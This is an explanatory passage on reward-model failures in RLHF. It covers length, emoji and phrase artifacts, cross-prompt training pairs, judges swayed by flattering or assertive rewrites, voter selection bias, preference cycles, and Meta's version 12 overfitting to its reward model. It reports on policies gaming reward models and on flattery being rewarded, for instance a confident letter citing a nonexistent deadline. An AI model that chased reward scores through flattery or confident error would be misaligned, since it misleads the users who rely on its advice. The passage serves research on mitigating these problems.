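Besides discarding pairs that differ too much in length or emoji count, Nie and colleagues track such features throughout training. They compare how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected responses, in the candidates that rejection sampling keeps and discards, and in the policy's output after each training stage. A sudden rise after reinforcement learning suggests that the reward model is the cause, though their experiment with hidden emojis showed that the policy can also copy features from earlier turns. The team also wrote a program that removed stock phrases such as "OMG" and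 "mind blown" from training examples and reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

Their reward model also favoured English responses to users who wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

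These targeted fixes only work for features someone has noticed. Filtering by length also discards some pairs in which the extra words were useful, so the reward model is trained on fewer examples of helpful detail.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues argue that same-prompt pairs are part of the problem. Both responses in such a pair are on topic, so a reward model may be able to predict the choice without using the prompt at all. They distinguish a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt, from an artifact A, which depends only on the two responses. Suppose that

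P(y₁ preferred) = σ(w_S S + w_A A).

If S and A were equal in every training pair, the data would determine only the sum w_S + w_A. A model that relied entirely on the contextual signal would fit exactly as well as one that relied entirely on the artifact, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. In real data S and A are not identical, but their weights become harder to estimate separately as the correlation between them increases.

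Their remedy adds pairs that put responses under the wrong prompt. For each example, they pick two other examples at random, which supplies four off-topic responses. They then keep the original prompt and add:

- eight pairs in which one of the two original responses beats an off-topic one
- six pairs in which two off-topic responses tie.

Under the tenant's prompt, for instance, either letter is a better response than a unit conversion, even one with an attractive layout. These pairs need no human labels. They differ from the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues proposed, in which annotators judge each response against its own prompt.

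Suppose bold type appears in 70% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones. In the eight new pairs, the originally preferred and rejected responses each make up half of the winners and half of the losers. Bold type therefore appears in 55% of both groups and no longer predicts which response wins.

Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter open model. Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so they ran this reward model on a random half of them and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They then trained a second reward model on 2.4 million old and new examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

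| Category | Ordinary training | With borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The gain comes from Safety and especially from Chat-Hard, where the ordinary model scored barely above chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain the lack of improvement in Reasoning but not its four-point drop. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward models soon surpassed the 84.15% average, reaching 94.1% on the same benchmark.

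A test with a planted artifact is more direct evidence, because the artifact was unrelated to quality. Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 candidates, some of which began with the phrase. The model trained with borrowed responses was less likely to choose candidates because of the phrase.

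They also trained policies with DPO on labels from each reward model. The average response fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, while the win rate against GPT-4 rose slightly, from 41.1% to 43.3%. The length-adjusted win rate rose much more, from 33.5% to 52.5%. The main benefit, then, was shorter responses that were about as appealing.

A reward model trained with borrowed responses could still take a shortcut by checking whether each response is on topic and then, between two on-topic letters, preferring the longer one. It would get all the new pairs right, because the ties penalise a preference for length only between off-topic responses. A policy in training rarely writes a unit conversion in reply to a tenant, so its reward depends mostly on how the reward model scores on-topic letters.

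### Changing the length but not the content

Kim and colleagues, whose work first appeared in November 2025, separate length from content more directly. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one and had GPT-4o-mini edit the responses. Some edits changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing a detail and elaborating on something else.

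A reference reward model then compared the length-edited versions with the other response in the pair. Pairs counted as length-biased if more than half of these comparisons reversed the model's original choice, which happened in 47% of pairs. This figure comes from a 3-billion-parameter reward model and pairs selected because the longer response had won, so it is not an estimate of how often length sways people.

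Two kinds of training example were built for the length-biased pairs. In the first, the response that was originally preferred is edited to match the length of the other response and is now labeled as rejected. In the second, an original response is labeled as preferred over a version of the same length with worse content.

After this training, the reward model agreed with people on 49.3% of the Chatbot Arena pairs where they had preferred a much shorter response, up from 24.9%. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The training removed most of the model's preference for length, but the model had still learned little about quality.

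The policies improved more than one would expect from these accuracies. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test, a policy trained against the new reward model beat Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for one trained against the old reward model. Its responses were about 45% shorter. Shorter responses alone don't explain the gain, because a policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length, wrote even shorter responses and won only 11.3% of the time. It is unclear how much the method would help a reward model that was already accurate.

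The method also assumes that an editor can change a response's length without changing its content. That is easy with filler but harder with explanation. A paragraph on why the deadline matters might seem redundant to a housing lawyer, but the tenant might need it.

### Flattery and confident error

A user chooses between two responses before finding out whether the advice works. Suppose tenants compare two letters, one that cites a nonexistent deadline and assures the tenant of victory, and one that correctly says the outcome is uncertain. If 70% prefer the first letter, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 higher than the second. More votes would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not correct it. Thumbs-up clicks rewarded agreeable responses in the GPT-4o update, and side-by-side choices can also reward them if users like the flattery when they read it.

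Tripathi and colleagues measured how much such features sway language models acting as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, while keeping the facts and leaving errors uncorrected. The table shows how often the judges switched to the rewritten answer, both when they chose between the two answers and when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

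| Rewritten to be | Choice between two answers | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A second experiment suggests why. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, and had judges evaluate pairs of responses that followed every rule. Judges who scored the two responses separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although they were told to consider only the formatting rules. They tended instead to pick the more assertive, wordier or more flattering response.

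Direct comparison also failed when one response really was worse. Judges were much less likely to choose a fully compliant response over one that broke one or two of the rules if the rule-breaking response sounded assertive. The accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

### Does separate scoring protect people too?

All the judges in these experiments were open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the results apply most directly to developers who use such models to label stored pairs. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assertive wording influences people too, but they did not test whether people are harder to sway when they score responses separately.

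The experimental finding would not justify a return to training on ordinary thumbs-up data. In the experiments, the same judge scored both responses to each prompt, so the prompt's difficulty and the judge's leniency affected both scores. In an ordinary log, the scores come from different users with different prompts. A product could collect ratings more safely by asking one user to rate both responses to a prompt before choosing between them.

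Scoring responses separately can also miss real differences between them. Nvidia's annotators often preferred one of two responses they had given the same score, although style may explain some of those preferences.

Scoring also doesn't help when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. A tenant who believes the false deadline will also give the letter containing it a high score. The developer could instead ask a housing lawyer, or ask the tenant to compare the letters again after the landlord has replied. Asking again depends on tenants coming back to answer, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad results.

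### Who votes, and on which pairs

Even unbiased comparisons reflect only the preferences of the users who vote. Suppose 20% of a product's users are enthusiasts, and 70% of enthusiasts prefer long answers, compared with 40% of other users. Then 46% of all users prefer long answers. But if enthusiasts vote on 50% of the comparisons they see and other users vote on 5%, long answers win 61.4% of the recorded votes.

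Propensities do not correct this bias, because they describe which pairs the system showed, not who chose to answer. The developer could weight each vote by the inverse of its group's response rate, which would recover the 46% in the example. This works only if voters and non-voters in each group have the same preferences. The developer must also know which groups matter, and logs do not include labels such as "enthusiast".

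The choice of conversations can also bias the reward model. When Nie and colleagues select conversations for annotation, they make sure that at least 10% are first turns, and they adjust the mix of regions and languages. They also limit each character to 3% of the conversations, which stops one popular character from dominating the reward model's training, but the judgements still come from annotators.

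Curators sometimes remove difficult pairs too. In the public collection that Liu and colleagues used, the curators had deleted pairs whose responses had similar scores, because the labels on such pairs are more likely to be wrong. The reward model is then trained on few close comparisons, which are common in reinforcement learning, where all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy and may differ only slightly in quality.

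### When users disagree

Giving each response a single reward also assumes that users' preferences fit on one scale. Suppose three tenants ask nearly the same question, and each could receive a firm letter (A), a polite letter (B) or a script for a phone call (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | A | B | C |
| Tenant 2 | B | C | A |
| Tenant 3 | C | A | B |

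Tenants 1 and 3 prefer A to B, tenants 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and tenants 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Each tenant's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the developer combines them. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the responses equal rewards and so predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model learns a reward gap of 0.69 for each pair and predicts that 80% of tenants prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C.

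Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. If 60% of users prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 77.8% prefer A to C. A developer can check this prediction by collecting the third comparison, which ordinary preference data rarely include.

One remedy is to include information in the prompt that distinguishes the users. If tenant 2 has written in their standing instructions that they want to avoid confrontation, the reward model can score the polite letter higher for that tenant and the firm one higher for tenant 1. A model that takes two responses as input can represent the cycle, but this does not determine which response the policy should give, because each one loses to another by two to one.

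The sources here do not establish how common such cycles are among users. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to compare responses from a public dataset and found inconsistent triples within each model's own judgments, in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Meta successfully trained on single, unfiltered labels, but the gains appeared mainly on test pairs where the annotators were unanimous. Those pairs exclude every case where annotators disagreed, so the gains are not evidence of how well the model serves people with minority tastes.

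### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

A reward model with many small errors can still rank ordinary responses fairly well. The errors matter more when a policy searches for high scores, because the search favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose quality and the reward model's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 responses will score about 3.3 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.7 above average. In practice, further optimisation can even reduce quality, since a feature that is harmless in moderation, such as emoji, can become irritating when the policy overuses it.

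Something similar seems to have happened at Meta. Version 11 of the chat-character model raised depth of engagement by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%. Version 12, mentioned earlier, won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

Before the release, version 12's win rate was only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from Meta's annotators and testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic that the reward model was trained on and moved into regions where that model's scores were unreliable.

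They also noticed that version 12 used far too many emojis, and changed the annotation guidelines and training data mix to reduce them. Emojis are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their use had also jumped in version 11, which was successful.

The team then decided that a new version's win rate under the reward model should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The team also monitors win rates on both internal and user traffic, and treats a large difference as a sign of overfitting. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and engagement rose again, with version 14 gaining 11.2% in depth and 8.8% in breadth.

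The exact threshold is based on one failure among eight releases, and Nie and colleagues themselves mention a ceiling of 70% when they discuss rejection sampling. A team working on another product with a different reward model would need to find its own limit.

A limit on each release also does not bound the total drift. If the reward gap is the same on every prompt, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Three such releases in a row would add up to a gap of 1.22, enough for the third to beat the original 77% of the time according to the same reward model. Every release would still pass if a bias towards flattery produced the whole gain. An A/B test is a check that does not depend on the reward model, but Meta's tests measured engagement, which flattery might also increase.
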